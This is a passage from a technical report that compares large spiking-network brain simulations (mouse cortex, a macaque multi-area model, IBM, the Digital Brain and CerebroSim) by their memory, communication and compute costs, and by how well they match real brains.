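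Arkhipov says the Allen Institute next aims to simulate the entire mouse brain. *CerebroSim*, which appeared in September 2026, still listed the Fugaku cortex simulation as the mouse example in its survey of the largest simulations, rather than a whole-brain simulation.

Computers have been able to simulate point-neuron networks the size of a whole mouse brain for years. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists several early runs of such networks. IBM's C2 simulator first ran a mouse-sized cortex of 8 million neurons, with 6,300 synapses per neuron, on 4,096 processors. It then ran a rat-sized network of 58 million neurons with 8,000 synapses each. That network had about 460 billion synapses in total, twice the estimated number in a mouse brain. The table compares some of these runs with the detailed models.

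| Network | Neurons | Type of neuron | Computer | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat-sized network, C2 | 58 million | Point | BlueGene/L | 65 |
| NEST network, 2012 | 20 million | Point | JUGENE | under 240 |
| NEST network | 64 million | Point | K computer | under 600 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | Multi-compartment | Fugaku | at most 32 |
| Part of mouse motor cortex | 10,073 | Multi-compartment | 64-node supercomputer | about 7,200 |

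The early runs demonstrated computing power more than they modeled a mouse or rat. They matched the number of neurons, but nobody had the data to give them the right cell types or wiring.

GPUs have since made networks of this size much more accessible. The smallest network that Golosio and colleagues tested ran on 128 GPUs and had 324 billion synapses, more than the estimate for a whole mouse brain, although it had fewer than half as many neurons. With the same number of synapses on each GPU, about 87 GPUs could hold all the synapses of a mouse brain. That is several times Schons's estimate of about 20 GPUs, but many universities and companies already have clusters of that size.

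Those synapses connected neurons at random, and a measured connectome would be harder to divide among the GPUs. Even so, the size of the machine needed to simulate a whole mouse brain depends mostly on the type of neuron. About a hundred GPUs should be enough to hold a model with point neurons, while a model with branching neurons would probably need a supercomputer like Fugaku and run hundreds of times slower than real time.

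## What has been run at macaque scale?

The best-documented simulation of a macaque's brain covers only part of its visual system. It has 24.2 billion synapses and 4.13 million LIF neurons, fewer than half as many neurons as the mouse cortex model that ran on Fugaku. A macaque's brain has about 6.4 billion neurons, so the model includes about 0.065% of them. The model is interesting for its layout, which connects many cortical areas over long distances.

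### Thirty-two patches of visual cortex

In *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*, Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2018) modelled 32 areas in one hemisphere that process vision or connect strongly to areas that do. They simulated a one-square-millimetre patch of each area, through the full thickness of the cortex and at natural neuron and synapse density. Each patch is adapted from the standard 77,000-neuron test network. The patches range from 73,251 neurons in the parahippocampal area TH to 197,936 in V1, the primary visual cortex.

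No connectome exists for any of these areas, so the team built the long-range wiring from tracing studies, in which researchers inject a substance into one area and see which cells elsewhere take it up. These studies show which areas connect and, for some pairs, how strongly. Where the strength had not been measured, the team estimated it from the distance between the areas, since connections weaken exponentially with distance. They then divided the synapses among layers and cell types. The densest connections between areas have about a million times as many synapses as the sparsest.

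About 35% of each neuron's inputs come from outside the model, either from the rest of its own area or from parts of the brain that the team left out. The model replaces all of these inputs with random spikes.

The first version of the network didn't behave like a cortex. Some neurons in the deep layers hardly fired, and giving them slightly more input tipped the whole network into constant, synchronised firing. The team worked out mathematically which connections most influenced this behaviour and adjusted them within the uncertainty of the anatomical data. The number of inputs changed by 11.3% on average.

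### Comparison with living monkeys

When long-range synapses had the same strength as local ones, the areas barely affected each other. The team therefore made the long-range excitatory synapses 1.9 times stronger onto excitatory neurons and 3.8 times stronger onto inhibitory ones. The network then produced bursts of activity that spread from area to area and lasted up to several seconds. The team calls this the metastable state, because the network is close to a tipping point. With a factor of 2.0 instead of 1.9, the network soon jumped to unrealistically high firing rates.

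Schmidt and colleagues compared the model's V1 with a recording of 140 neurons from the V1 of a lightly anaesthetised macaque with no visual stimulus. They measured how strongly the activity fluctuated at each frequency. The model's total squared deviation from the recording was 44 with the factor of 1.9, 793 with 1.0 and 2,180 with 2.5. The spread of firing rates across neurons also matched the recording well, although the model's activity fluctuated too strongly at 20 to 40 Hz.

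They also compared the model with fMRI scans of six lightly anaesthetised macaques, which track blood oxygen as an indirect measure of activity. For every pair of areas, they calculated how closely activity rose and fell together in both the model and the scans. The model's pattern had a correlation of 0.44 with the monkeys' average pattern, while the anatomical connections alone gave 0.34. The individual monkeys' patterns had an average correlation of only 0.31 with each other, so these scans could hardly have distinguished a better model from this one. The model's frontal areas were too weakly linked to the rest, and its areas formed different groups from those in the scans.

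This is more testing than the mouse cortex model has had, but it still only compares the model with a resting brain. The team chose the factor of 1.9 partly because it produced slow fluctuations, which also helped the model match the V1 recording. Although the model represents the visual system, nobody gave it an image as input.

Statistics like these also reveal little about individual synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on the 77,000-neuron network from which the patches derive. In that network, replacing every synaptic weight with its group's average left the measured correlations unchanged. A theory that treats groups of neurons as units, without simulating spikes, can also predict the network's average activity and correlations. A network can therefore pass such tests even if most of its individual weights are wrong.

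### From a supercomputer to 32 GPUs

The model has become a common test of simulators, so there are timings for the same network on very different hardware.

| Year | Hardware | Building the network | Computing one simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,024 Blue Gene/Q nodes | about 5 min | about 12 min |
| 2021 | One Nvidia TITAN RTX graphics card | 6 min | 8.4 min |
| 2022 | 32 nodes, each with two 64-core processors | 69.5 s | 47.9 s |
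| 2022 | 32 Nvidia V100 GPUs | 957 s | 15.3 s |
| 2025 | 32 Nvidia V100 GPUs | 55.5 s | 15.0 s |

The times from 2021 onwards are for the metastable state. Both 2022 results come from Tiddia, Golosio and colleagues, in *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex*. They compared the distributions of firing rates, spike timing and correlations from the GPU and CPU versions of the NEST simulator, and found that the two versions differed no more than two runs of the same version with different random numbers.

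The 2025 improvement came almost entirely from building the network faster. The older GPU software created the connections on the CPU and then copied them to the GPUs, which took 686 seconds when Golosio and colleagues timed it again. Their new software creates the connections directly in GPU memory and takes 55.5 seconds. For a run of ten simulated seconds, this cuts the total time from about 14 minutes to three and a half.

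The GPUs also no longer exchange messages during construction. If a connection is random, the GPUs holding the sending and receiving neurons both need to identify the neurons it links. The software gives both GPUs the same seed, so they generate the same random numbers and identify the same neurons.

### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

The 2021 run used seeds in a more radical way. At 8 bytes each, the model's synapses would take 194 GB, and the TITAN RTX has 24 GB. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny at the University of Sussex got round this with procedural connectivity, in which the computer works out a neuron's synapses afresh each time the neuron fires. In outline, it works like this:

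1. Before the run, the computer stores a rule for each pair of neuron groups. The rule gives the number of synapses from one group to the other and the average and spread of their strengths and delays. The model has 254 groups, so there are at most 64,516 rules, which take up a few megabytes.
2. When a neuron fires, the computer starts a random-number generator from a seed that belongs to that neuron.
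3. The computer uses these numbers to pick the neuron's targets and the strength and delay of each synapse. If the neuron contacts a tenth of a group, for example, each number can determine how many neurons to skip before the next target.
4. It adds the spike's effect to each target's input and discards the list. The next time the neuron fires, the same seed produces the same list.

The method uses arithmetic in place of memory, and GPUs can do a lot of arithmetic. According to *Supercomputer in your bedroom* (Vowles, 2021), Eugene Izhikevich used a similar method in 2006, when computers were too slow for it to be widely useful. Knight and Nowotny's card had roughly 2,000 times the computing power available then.

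The single card took 504 seconds per simulated second. The 32 V100s took 15.3 seconds, or 490 seconds of GPU time, which is almost the same. But the V100s spent about half of that time exchanging spikes and waiting for each other, which a single card doesn't have to do. Assuming the two kinds of GPU are equally fast, regenerating the synapses therefore seems to take about twice as much GPU time as reading them from memory.

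According to Vowles's announcement, the method lets a desktop computer simulate "brain models of almost unlimited size". That is true of the memory needed for synapses, but only if the synapses are random and never change.

A seed is far too short to describe a measured connectome, whose wiring isn't random. A 64-bit seed can select one of $2^{64}$ networks, but there are about $2^{177{,}000{,}000}$ ways to place the fly's 15 million connections among its 139,255 neurons, even before assigning their strengths. The chance that any seed would generate the fly's actual wiring is effectively zero. Regularities in the wiring could shorten the description, but the computer would still have to store everything that couldn't be derived from them.

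If learning strengthens a synapse during the run, the seed will still regenerate its original strength, so the computer has to store the new one. Tiddia and colleagues point out that Knight and Nowotny's simulator supports synapses that learn, but not together with procedural connectivity. Storing just one 4-byte strength for each of the model's synapses would take 97 GB, four times the card's memory.

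### Traffic between areas

In the macaque model, unlike in a random network, most spikes stay in the area where they began, and the rest travel along connections of very different sizes. The fly and mouse runs were much weaker tests of how simulators handle such uneven traffic, because the fly's brain fits on one device and the mouse cortex software sent every spike to every node.

Tiddia and colleagues put one area on each GPU. On average, only about 3% of the spikes in an area had to go to other areas, and the highest share for any area was about 16%. The CPU version of NEST assigns neurons to processors in turn, which balances the load but scatters each area across the machine. Communication took 29.7 of the CPU version's 47.9 seconds and 8.0 of the GPU version's 15.3 seconds. This gap in communication time accounts for two-thirds of the difference in total time.

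Sending so few spikes takes half the time partly because the GPUs have to exchange them so often. Signals between areas travel at 3.5 metres per second in the model, but the delays vary randomly, and a few are as short as one time step of 0.1 ms. The GPUs therefore have to exchange spikes at every step, or 10,000 times per simulated second, and each exchange takes 0.8 ms on average.

The communication time also includes the time that GPUs spend waiting for the busiest area. The patches have fairly similar numbers of synapses, because areas with fewer neurons have more synapses per neuron. V1's neurons receive about 3,950 synapses on average and TH's about 14,000, so both patches have around a billion. But activity varies between areas and from moment to moment.

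More realistic activity slows the simulation. With weak long-range synapses, the same 32 GPUs took 6.5 seconds per simulated second. Strengthening those synapses enough to match the recordings raised this to 15.3 seconds, because the neurons fired more often and more of them fired together. On ordinary processors, the metastable network stopped getting faster at 32 nodes, when communication took up most of the time.

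### Machines with as many neurons as a monkey

In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced a neuromorphic computer called Darwin Monkey, or Wukong. Science and Technology Daily's *突破性进展!国际首台,研制成功* (2025) reports that it has 960 chips, typically uses about 2,000 watts, and supports more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* calls this roughly on par with a macaque's brain.

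Darwin Monkey's two billion neurons are about a third of the number in a macaque's brain, but it falls much further short in synapses. Its 100 billion synapses allow about 50 per neuron when all its neurons are in use, compared with 5,900 in the multi-area model. At 5,900 per neuron, they would be enough for only 17 million neurons, which is 0.3% of a macaque's total but still four times the number in the multi-area model.

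Intel's Hala Point, which has fewer synapses than a mouse brain, also has few synapses relative to its number of neurons, with room for about 111 per neuron. Intel compares its neuron count to that of a capuchin monkey's cortex, but says the machine is not intended for neuroscience modelling.

These figures are the most neurons and synapses the machines can hold, and they may hold far fewer in a real model. Data Center Dynamics reports that Hala Point has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. The fly connectome took up 12 of them, so at that rate Hala Point could hold 96 fly brains, or about 13 million neurons, just over 1% of its advertised 1.15 billion. More neurons would fit if the network's wiring were less uneven.

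Few details are public about the brains Darwin Monkey has simulated. Guangming Daily's *神经拟态类脑计算机“悟空”问世* (2025) says it can "preliminarily" simulate a worm, a zebrafish, a mouse and a macaque, but doesn't give the models' sizes. *DarwinWafer* (2025) describes a mouse model that ran on 32 chips of related hardware, with about 9.5 million neurons and 500 million synapses, or 14% of a mouse's neurons and 0.2% of its synapses. The model's connectivity had a correlation of 0.645 with a real mouse's, but this doesn't show whether its activity was realistic. Until someone publishes similar figures for the macaque, Darwin Monkey is better evidence of how many model neurons can fit in a low-power machine than of the compute needed to simulate a monkey's brain.

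### What a whole macaque brain would need

The formulas above give the requirements for simulating a complete macaque brain of LIF neurons, but the result depends on the number of synapses per neuron. The earlier estimate used the mouse value of 3,100. The multi-area model has 5,900, or about 9,500 if we include the inputs that it replaces with random spikes. The table assumes real time, event-driven synapses and 10 spikes per second. Its last column assumes that each 64 GB GPU holds 2.53 billion synapses, as in the simulation by Golosio and colleagues.

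| Synapses per neuron | Total synapses | Arithmetic (FLOP/s) | Memory at 8 bytes | Memory at 25 bytes | GPUs to hold the synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 | $2.0 \times 10^{13}$ | $5.2 \times 10^{14}$ | 160 TB | 500 TB | 7,900 |
| 5,900 | $3.8 \times 10^{13}$ | $7.0 \times 10^{14}$ | 300 TB | 940 TB | 14,900 |
| 9,500 | $6.1 \times 10^{13}$ | $9.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 490 TB | 1,520 TB | 24,000 |

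The first row is probably the closest. The other two apply figures from the cortex to the whole brain, but most of a macaque's neurons are in the cerebellum, where the numerous granule cells have only a few inputs each. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2007) found about 1.7 billion neurons in the cortex. At 9,500 synapses each, these would have $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ synapses, so the first row's total leaves a reasonable number for the rest of the brain.

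Machines large enough to hold such a model already exist. The Leonardo Booster supercomputer in Italy has 13,824 of these GPUs, and Golosio and colleagues estimate that it could hold $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ synapses. They expect the newer JUPITER machine in Germany to hold $10^{14}$, more than any row of the table. Both figures are projections. The largest network they ran had $2.59 \times 10^{12}$ synapses, about 13% of the number in the first row.

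Nearly all of those GPUs would be needed for their memory. Storing the synapses would take 7,900 GPUs, while about 30 could do the first row's arithmetic at their theoretical peak. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise conclude that memory capacity and the links between chips now limit mammalian simulations more than processing power does.

The multi-area model gives a rough estimate of simulation speed. Its neurons fired about 14.6 times per second on average, so each of the 32 GPUs delivered around 700 million spikes to synapses per second of computing time. At that rate, 7,900 GPUs would take about 35 seconds to simulate one second of the whole brain. Newer GPUs would be faster. With procedural connectivity, a single GPU working at the same rate would take more than three days to simulate that second, and the 77 GB needed for the neurons alone would not fit on a TITAN RTX.

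The 35-second estimate assumes that communication takes no larger a share of the time than it did with 32 GPUs, which is optimistic. V1 covers roughly 1,000 square millimetres in each hemisphere, and one GPU could hold about three square millimetres, so V1 alone would occupy hundreds of GPUs. Many of the inputs that the multi-area model replaces with random spikes would instead come from neurons simulated on other GPUs. More than 3% of spikes would then have to travel to another GPU, and nobody has measured how many more.

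## What do human-scale runs show?

Computers have been running networks with at least as many neurons as a human brain since 2012, although nobody has published a run of a whole macaque brain or shown that a model of a mouse or macaque brain reproduces the real one. A run at human scale is possible without a map of the brain because it needs only a number of neurons, a rule for connecting them at random and a computer with enough memory. IBM simulated a network with six times as many neurons as a human brain, twelve years before researchers published the connectome of an adult fly.

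Human-sized runs are good tests of total memory and communication, because the computer has to hold trillions of synapses and deliver spikes between thousands of chips. They are much weaker tests of whether the model behaves like a brain, because they are done without measuring the wiring, fitting the neurons to recordings or checking the model against a living brain.

### IBM's cat and its critics

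In November 2009, IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. *Digital Twin Brain* reports that it had 1.617 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses. It ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 TB of memory, or about 16 bytes per synapse. Simulating one second took 643 seconds for each 1 Hz of average firing rate (one spike per neuron per second), which comes to about 3.4 hours at the listed rate of 19.1 Hz.

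The work won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for achievements in supercomputing. Within days of the announcement, Henry Markram wrote an angry open letter to IBM's chief technology officer. Markram led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was using an IBM supercomputer to simulate a single column of rat cortex down to its ion channels. In the letter, he accused IBM of deceiving the public, arguing that the model's neurons were points without branches or realistic channels and that the network was less complex than an ant's brain.

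IBM had simulated as many neurons and synapses as it reported, and it won the prize for that advance in computing. The letter objected to calling the simulation "cat-scale" because the term suggested that the network worked like a cat's brain, which the neuron count didn't show.

IBM's next simulator, Compass, modelled networks of the company's brain-inspired TrueNorth chips. In 2012 it simulated 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, and later that year IBM used the Sequoia supercomputer to simulate about 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. IBM said this was not a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain. Each TrueNorth synapse is either on or off, so storing it takes only one bit. At that size, 137 trillion synapses take about 17 TB, compared with 1,100 TB at 8 bytes each.

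The table lists some of the largest runs.

| Published | Network | Neurons | Synapses | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | IBM, cat scale | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 643 per spike per second |
| 2012 | IBM Compass, Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 388 |
| 2012 | IBM Compass, Sequoia | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 |
| 2014 | NEST, K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 2,481 |
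| 2019 | Layered cortex, K computer | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 322 |
| 2021 | Human-sized cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | not listed | 416 |
| 2024 | Digital Brain, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 |
| 2026 | CerebroSim, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not reported |

Neuron count is a poor measure of how hard a run is. *Digital Twin Brain* puts about 69 billion of the human brain's neurons in the cerebellum, with an average of only 85 synapses each. That makes about 5.9 trillion synapses, fewer than in IBM's cat-scale network. A team can therefore reach 80% of the human neuron count by simulating the cerebellum, with only a small fraction of the brain's synapses.

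### One scientist's brain on 14,012 GPUs

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai built a human-sized network, the Digital Brain, from MRI scans of Jianfeng Feng and tried to make it resemble his brain. Feng is the corresponding author of the paper describing it, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022). The journal version appeared in December 2024.

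The team divided the brain into 23,863 cubes, called voxels, with 3 mm sides. They assigned neurons to each voxel in proportion to its grey matter, with an average of about 834,000 per cortical voxel. They used diffusion MRI, which traces bundles of nerve fibres from the movement of water along them, to estimate the probability that a neuron in one voxel connects to neurons in another. They then drew the individual connections at random. Diffusion MRI doesn't show which way a fibre carries signals. It also doesn't show the wiring within a voxel, so for the layers of the cortex the team used a template based on the visual cortex of cats.

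The model has 86 billion LIF neurons and a reported 47.8 trillion synapses. Cortical neurons receive an average of 1,000 inputs, and cerebellar neurons receive 100. Multiplying the number of neurons in each region by their average inputs gives about 24 trillion, almost exactly half the reported total. The likely reason is that every connection acts through two types of receptor, one fast and one slow, and the team counted each as a synapse. If so, the network has about 280 connections per neuron, far fewer than Schons's best guess of 2,000 for the human brain.

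Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired at about 7 spikes per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. The run time less than doubled while the firing rate more than quadrupled, so much of the work must be independent of the number of spikes. The GPUs exchanged spikes once per simulated millisecond, and each had to wait for the slowest before continuing.

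Uneven wiring made this waiting worse. In the brainstem, neurons in the best-connected voxel have 35 times as many outgoing connections as those in the least-connected one. Filling each GPU with neurons until it ran out of memory would have left some GPUs with far more traffic than others. The team instead put groups of neurons that exchange many spikes on the same GPU, which cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to about half.

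The GPUs are also arranged in groups. Each GPU sends spikes directly to others in its own group, and to other groups through a bridge GPU that passes them on. With 14,012 GPUs, this reduces the number of GPUs that each one might have to communicate with directly from about 14,000 to on the order of the square root, or about 120.

Lu and colleagues estimate from their experiments that simulating ten times as many synapses per neuron would take about nine times the hardware, or around 126,000 of the same 16 GB GPUs.

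Wang and Aimone (2024), of Sandia National Laboratories, are more optimistic in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*. They reason that the Digital Brain had roughly a tenth of the human brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of an exascale machine's FLOP/s, so the largest computers are in the right range for simulating every synapse. But they put the human total at $10^{15}$ synapses, and the model's 47.8 trillion is closer to a twentieth of that. Their comparison also uses FLOP/s, while GPU memory was the main limit on the model's size.

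### Comparing the model with brain scans

Unlike IBM, Lu and colleagues compared their model with the brain it was meant to represent. They converted the model's spikes into predicted functional MRI signals. While Feng was resting, the predicted signals and those measured in Feng's brain had an average correlation of 0.93 across voxels.

That figure mostly measures how well the model could be steered toward the scan. At each point in time, an algorithm compared the model with the scan and adjusted the strengths of the synapses to bring the model closer to it. The team then ran the model again with those changing strengths. A resting scan has 400 images of 23,863 voxels each, which gives about 9.5 million measurements, or one for every 5 million reported synapses. To make the problem manageable, the team estimated one distribution of strengths shared by all neurons of the same type in each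 voxel, or in each layer of a cortical voxel.

They also did the fitting on a much smaller network, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron. They report that larger networks with the same structure produce highly consistent signals, so they could reuse the fitted values at full scale, which saves a lot of computing. But this consistency also means that the scans can hardly be used to distinguish the full network from one with 0.2% of its neurons, so matching the scans is no evidence that the other 99.8% were necessary.

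In a second, more demanding experiment, the subject looked at 30 pictures, one at a time, and rated how pleasant each one was. Lu and colleagues fitted the input to the model's primary visual cortex from the scans of this task, but kept the rest of the model as it was in the resting state. The correlation was above 0.98 in the fitted visual area and averaged 0.53 over the whole brain, with 0.79 in the cerebellum and 0.35 in the brainstem. Regions with more connections to the visual input tended to match better, which suggests that the wiring from the scans carried useful information.

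The team could also predict the subject's ratings from the model's activity, with a correlation of 0.575, which accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings. The input came from the subject's visual cortex during the same task, so it may already have contained some of the information about the ratings. Running the model with shuffled connections would show how much the wiring contributed, as the same test did for the simulated flies searching for odours.

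Wang and Aimone call this the first study at such a scale to use measured biological constraints and aim at a cognitive task, but note that the experiments represent the brain only coarsely. That description is fair, because a voxel's signal averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons and changes over seconds, so very different patterns of spikes can produce the same scan. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting these signals is a limited test of the model's value to neuroscience. They also list the model's omissions, including synaptic delays and learning.

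### CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses

The largest run with as many neurons as a human brain came in September 2026. *CerebroSim* describes a network of 86 billion LIF neurons and 100 trillion synapses, which ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The synapse count is at the low end of published estimates for a human brain and about twice the Digital Brain's.

The wiring again comes from MRI and diffusion scans, with random connections within the limits that the scans set. The developers, at Sun Yat-sen University, divided the cortex into 18,432 voxels, exactly the number of nodes in the run, and the rest of the brain into 1,536, exactly a twelfth as many. They don't explain these numbers, but they seem to have divided the brain to suit the computer.

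Synapses in the model never change. The developers left out plasticity because they think the biological evidence is too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain.

Memory determines the smallest machine that can run the model. The whole brain needs at least 4,608 nodes, each with 64 GB of fast memory and 512 GB of slower memory. Together these hold about 2.65 PB, so the network takes at most 26.5 bytes per synapse. That is close to the upper figure of 25 bytes in the earlier estimates, which gave 2.5 PB for a brain with 100 trillion synapses. At 26.5 bytes per synapse, LineShine's full 22,680 nodes could hold about 490 trillion synapses, nearly three times Schons's best guess for the human brain but half the highest estimate.

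The developers also tested a form of procedural connectivity, the method that let the macaque model fit on a single graphics card. It reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original in a test on 144 nodes with 0.78% of the brain's regions. It isn't clear whether the full-sized timing runs used it.

### Sending spikes around 18,432 nodes

Communication was the harder problem. The program ran as 294,912 parallel processes, and each had to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages averaging only 357 bytes. Network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending each message separately would have used less than a tenth of their capacity.

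CerebroSim combines small messages that are going in the same direction. Intermediate processes unpack them, keep what they need and forward the rest. Spikes in the model, as in the brain, take time to reach their targets, about 76 time steps on average, so the computer can send the most urgent spikes first and move the others while it is calculating. These methods improved performance by 59 to 262% compared with standard operations that send every spike to every process, which the mouse cortex run used.

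Increasing the number of nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 made the whole-brain simulation about 3.8 times faster, an efficiency of 94%. A quarter of the brain on 9,216 nodes and half of it on 18,432 both have about 2.3 million neurons per node. The quarter-brain simulation kept an efficiency of 90%, but the half-brain simulation fell to 71% because the computer could no longer do all the communication during the calculation. The work per node was the same, so the drop must come from the greater size of the network and the machine, an effect that no run on a small part of a brain would have exposed.

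CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, about 1.1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used (2.2 exaFLOP/s). This is close to the 1.4% that the mouse simulator reached on Fugaku. LineShine is the fastest computer in the world by the usual ranking, which measures dense arithmetic. *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) reports that it reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s on that measure, but only 22 petaFLOP/s on a second benchmark that depends much more on moving data. CerebroSim's speed is very close to LineShine's result on the second benchmark, which is a better guide to whether a computer can simulate a brain than the speed used for the ranking.

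CerebroSim's real-time factor can't be calculated. The calculation took about 2,900 seconds (48 minutes), but the paper doesn't report how much brain activity this covered or the length of a time step.

We can't work out the simulated time from the number of operations, because we don't know how many the program does per neuron. At 24.44 petaFLOP/s, 2,900 seconds allows about $7 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The minimal count used earlier, with 10 spikes per second and steps of 0.1 ms, gives $5.3 \times 10^{15}$ operations per simulated second for a brain with 100 trillion synapses. By that count, the run would have simulated more than three and a half hours of brain activity, several times faster than real time. That is hardly believable, and the developers would surely have announced it. The program probably does many more operations per neuron than the minimal count.

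The developers report even less about what the simulated brain did. They show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels of the cortex that processes touch, once in a normal condition and once in a condition meant to represent epilepsy. The firing is steady in the normal condition and more clustered and irregular in the epileptic one. They describe these differences by eye and don't compare the spikes with recordings from people. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI. So far, CerebroSim's performance as a computer program has been tested far more thoroughly than its likeness to a real brain. The macaque model, with its 4 million neurons, has been tested more thoroughly for that likeness.

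### Millions of neurons per node

CerebroSim has about 4.7 million neurons per node, while the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku had 62 neurons per node. The table compares these runs with two others.

| Network | Type of neuron | Nodes | Neurons per node | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain | LIF | 3,503 | 24.6 million | 556 |
| CerebroSim | LIF | 18,432 | 4.7 million | 1,160 |
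| Random network, Golosio and colleagues | Point | 256 | 900,000 | 11,250 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | Multi-compartment | 145,728 | 62 | 2,900 |

A LineShine node has 608 processor cores and a theoretical peak of 120.6 teraFLOP/s. Its peak is about 36 times that of a Fugaku node, and it has 18 times as much memory. These hardware differences explain only a small part of the gap, because CerebroSim still has about 2,100 times as many neurons per unit of peak arithmetic speed as the mouse model.

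Most of the remaining difference comes from the neuron models. By the earlier counts, a neuron with 300 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments takes about 6,000 times as many operations as an LIF neuron. The mouse team also put few neurons on each processor to make the simulation faster. The comparison can't show exactly how much compute the extra detail requires, because CerebroSim's speed relative to real time is unknown. But it shows why a mouse cortex needed most of Fugaku while a network with 9,500 times as many neurons fits on LineShine.

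The first three rows show a similar trade-off between neurons and synapses. The Digital Brain has the most neurons per node, but few synapses per neuron. The random network has a twenty-seventh as many neurons per node, but each has so many inputs that the network still has about 10 billion synapses per node, compared with 13.6 billion for the Digital Brain and 5.4 billion for CerebroSim.

### The planned run on JUPITER

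Another group, centred on the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, wants to simulate fewer neurons with more realistic numbers of synapses. In December 2025, Golosio and colleagues projected that their software could run $2 \times 10^{10}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ synapses on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer. The network would have roughly as many neurons as a human cortex, with 5,000 synapses each. It would have less than a quarter of CerebroSim's neurons but the same number of synapses, so storing the synapses would take a similar amount of memory.

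A network of $10^{14}$ synapses might have far fewer connections than a real human cortex. Golosio and colleagues describe a network of $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ synapses as having about 10% of the human cortex's connections. By that estimate, $10^{14}$ synapses would be less than a third of the total.

News coverage has made the project sound further along than it is. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writes that the team had demonstrated such a network on JUPITER, but also describes the simulation as still to come. The largest network in the team's paper ran on 1,024 GPUs of a different machine, Leonardo, and had 2.59 trillion synapses. The projected network is 39 times larger. The team does not seem to have published a full-sized run by early December 2026.

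The projection covers whether the network would fit, not how fast it would run. CerebroSim's half-brain test shows how communication can become a bottleneck as the network grows.

Markus Diesmann, who leads the project at Jülich, argues that size matters for the science as well as the engineering, because large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones. If so, some questions about the brain need a full-sized model, even a crude one. Thomas Nowotny, who helped develop the method for running the macaque model on one graphics card, doubts how much such a model can reveal. Tangermann quotes him as saying that simulations the size of a brain may be possible but simulations of the brain are not. The Digital Brain partly supports Nowotny's caution, since its 200-million-neuron version matched the scans without the remaining 85.8 billion neurons. But functional MRI may be too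 coarse to reveal the effects Diesmann expects. Testing for them would then require recording individual neurons across much more of the brain than anyone can now.

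## How much could learning, finer detail and fitting add to the cost?

Most of the large simulations kept synapses fixed, gave each neuron a single voltage, and covered only seconds of activity. Their parameters came from earlier experiments or from fitting smaller models. Removing any of these shortcuts takes more computing time or memory. Benchmarks of the same network with and without a shortcut give a fairly good estimate of the multiplier in some cases, but in others it depends on biology that nobody has measured.

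### Synapses that learn

Modellers often represent learning with spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which strengthens a synapse if its sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. An event-driven program with fixed synapses accesses each synapse only when the sending neuron fires. If the synapses follow STDP, the program also has to access them when the receiving neuron fires, which roughly doubles the number of accesses. Each access also takes longer, because the program has to calculate and save a new weight.

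*Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers* (Zenke and Gerstner, 2014) describes an efficient method that gives each neuron a few numbers, called traces, so the program doesn't have to store every past spike. A trace jumps when the neuron fires and then decays, so its value shows how recently the neuron was active. A synapse's weight changes only when one of the two neurons it connects fires.

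*Even Faster SNN Simulation with Lazy+Event-driven Plasticity and Shared Atomics* (2021) reports that delaying synapse updates until they were needed made a GPU simulation five times faster than updating every synapse at every time step.

Learning slows even an efficient program. The 2006 simulator review *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* timed one network on eight processors. The network ran 6.5 times slower than real time with fixed synapses and 14 times slower with STDP, so learning multiplied the run time by about 2.2.

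*Plastic Arbor* (Luboeinski, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) has the most useful benchmark. It extends Arbor, a simulator for branching neurons, and compares run times for the same network with and without STDP at three levels of detail. The network has 16,384 neurons with about 1,000 synapses each. The times are for simulating 0.2 seconds of activity on a 64-core processor.

| Compartments per neuron | Fixed synapses | With STDP | Multiplier | Extra time |
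|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 s | 11.36 s | 3.5 | 8.1 s |
| 45 | 4.64 s | 13.18 s | 2.8 | 8.5 s |
| about 1,625 | 43.07 s | 52.48 s | 1.2 | 9.4 s |

STDP adds eight or nine seconds to the run time in every row, so it slows simple neurons by a larger factor than detailed ones. The extra time for learning therefore adds to the extra time for branches instead of multiplying it. With fixed synapses, going from one compartment to 1,625 makes the run 13 times as long, and adding STDP to a one-compartment network makes it 3.5 times as long. Doing both made it 16 times as long, whereas multiplying the two factors would give 47.

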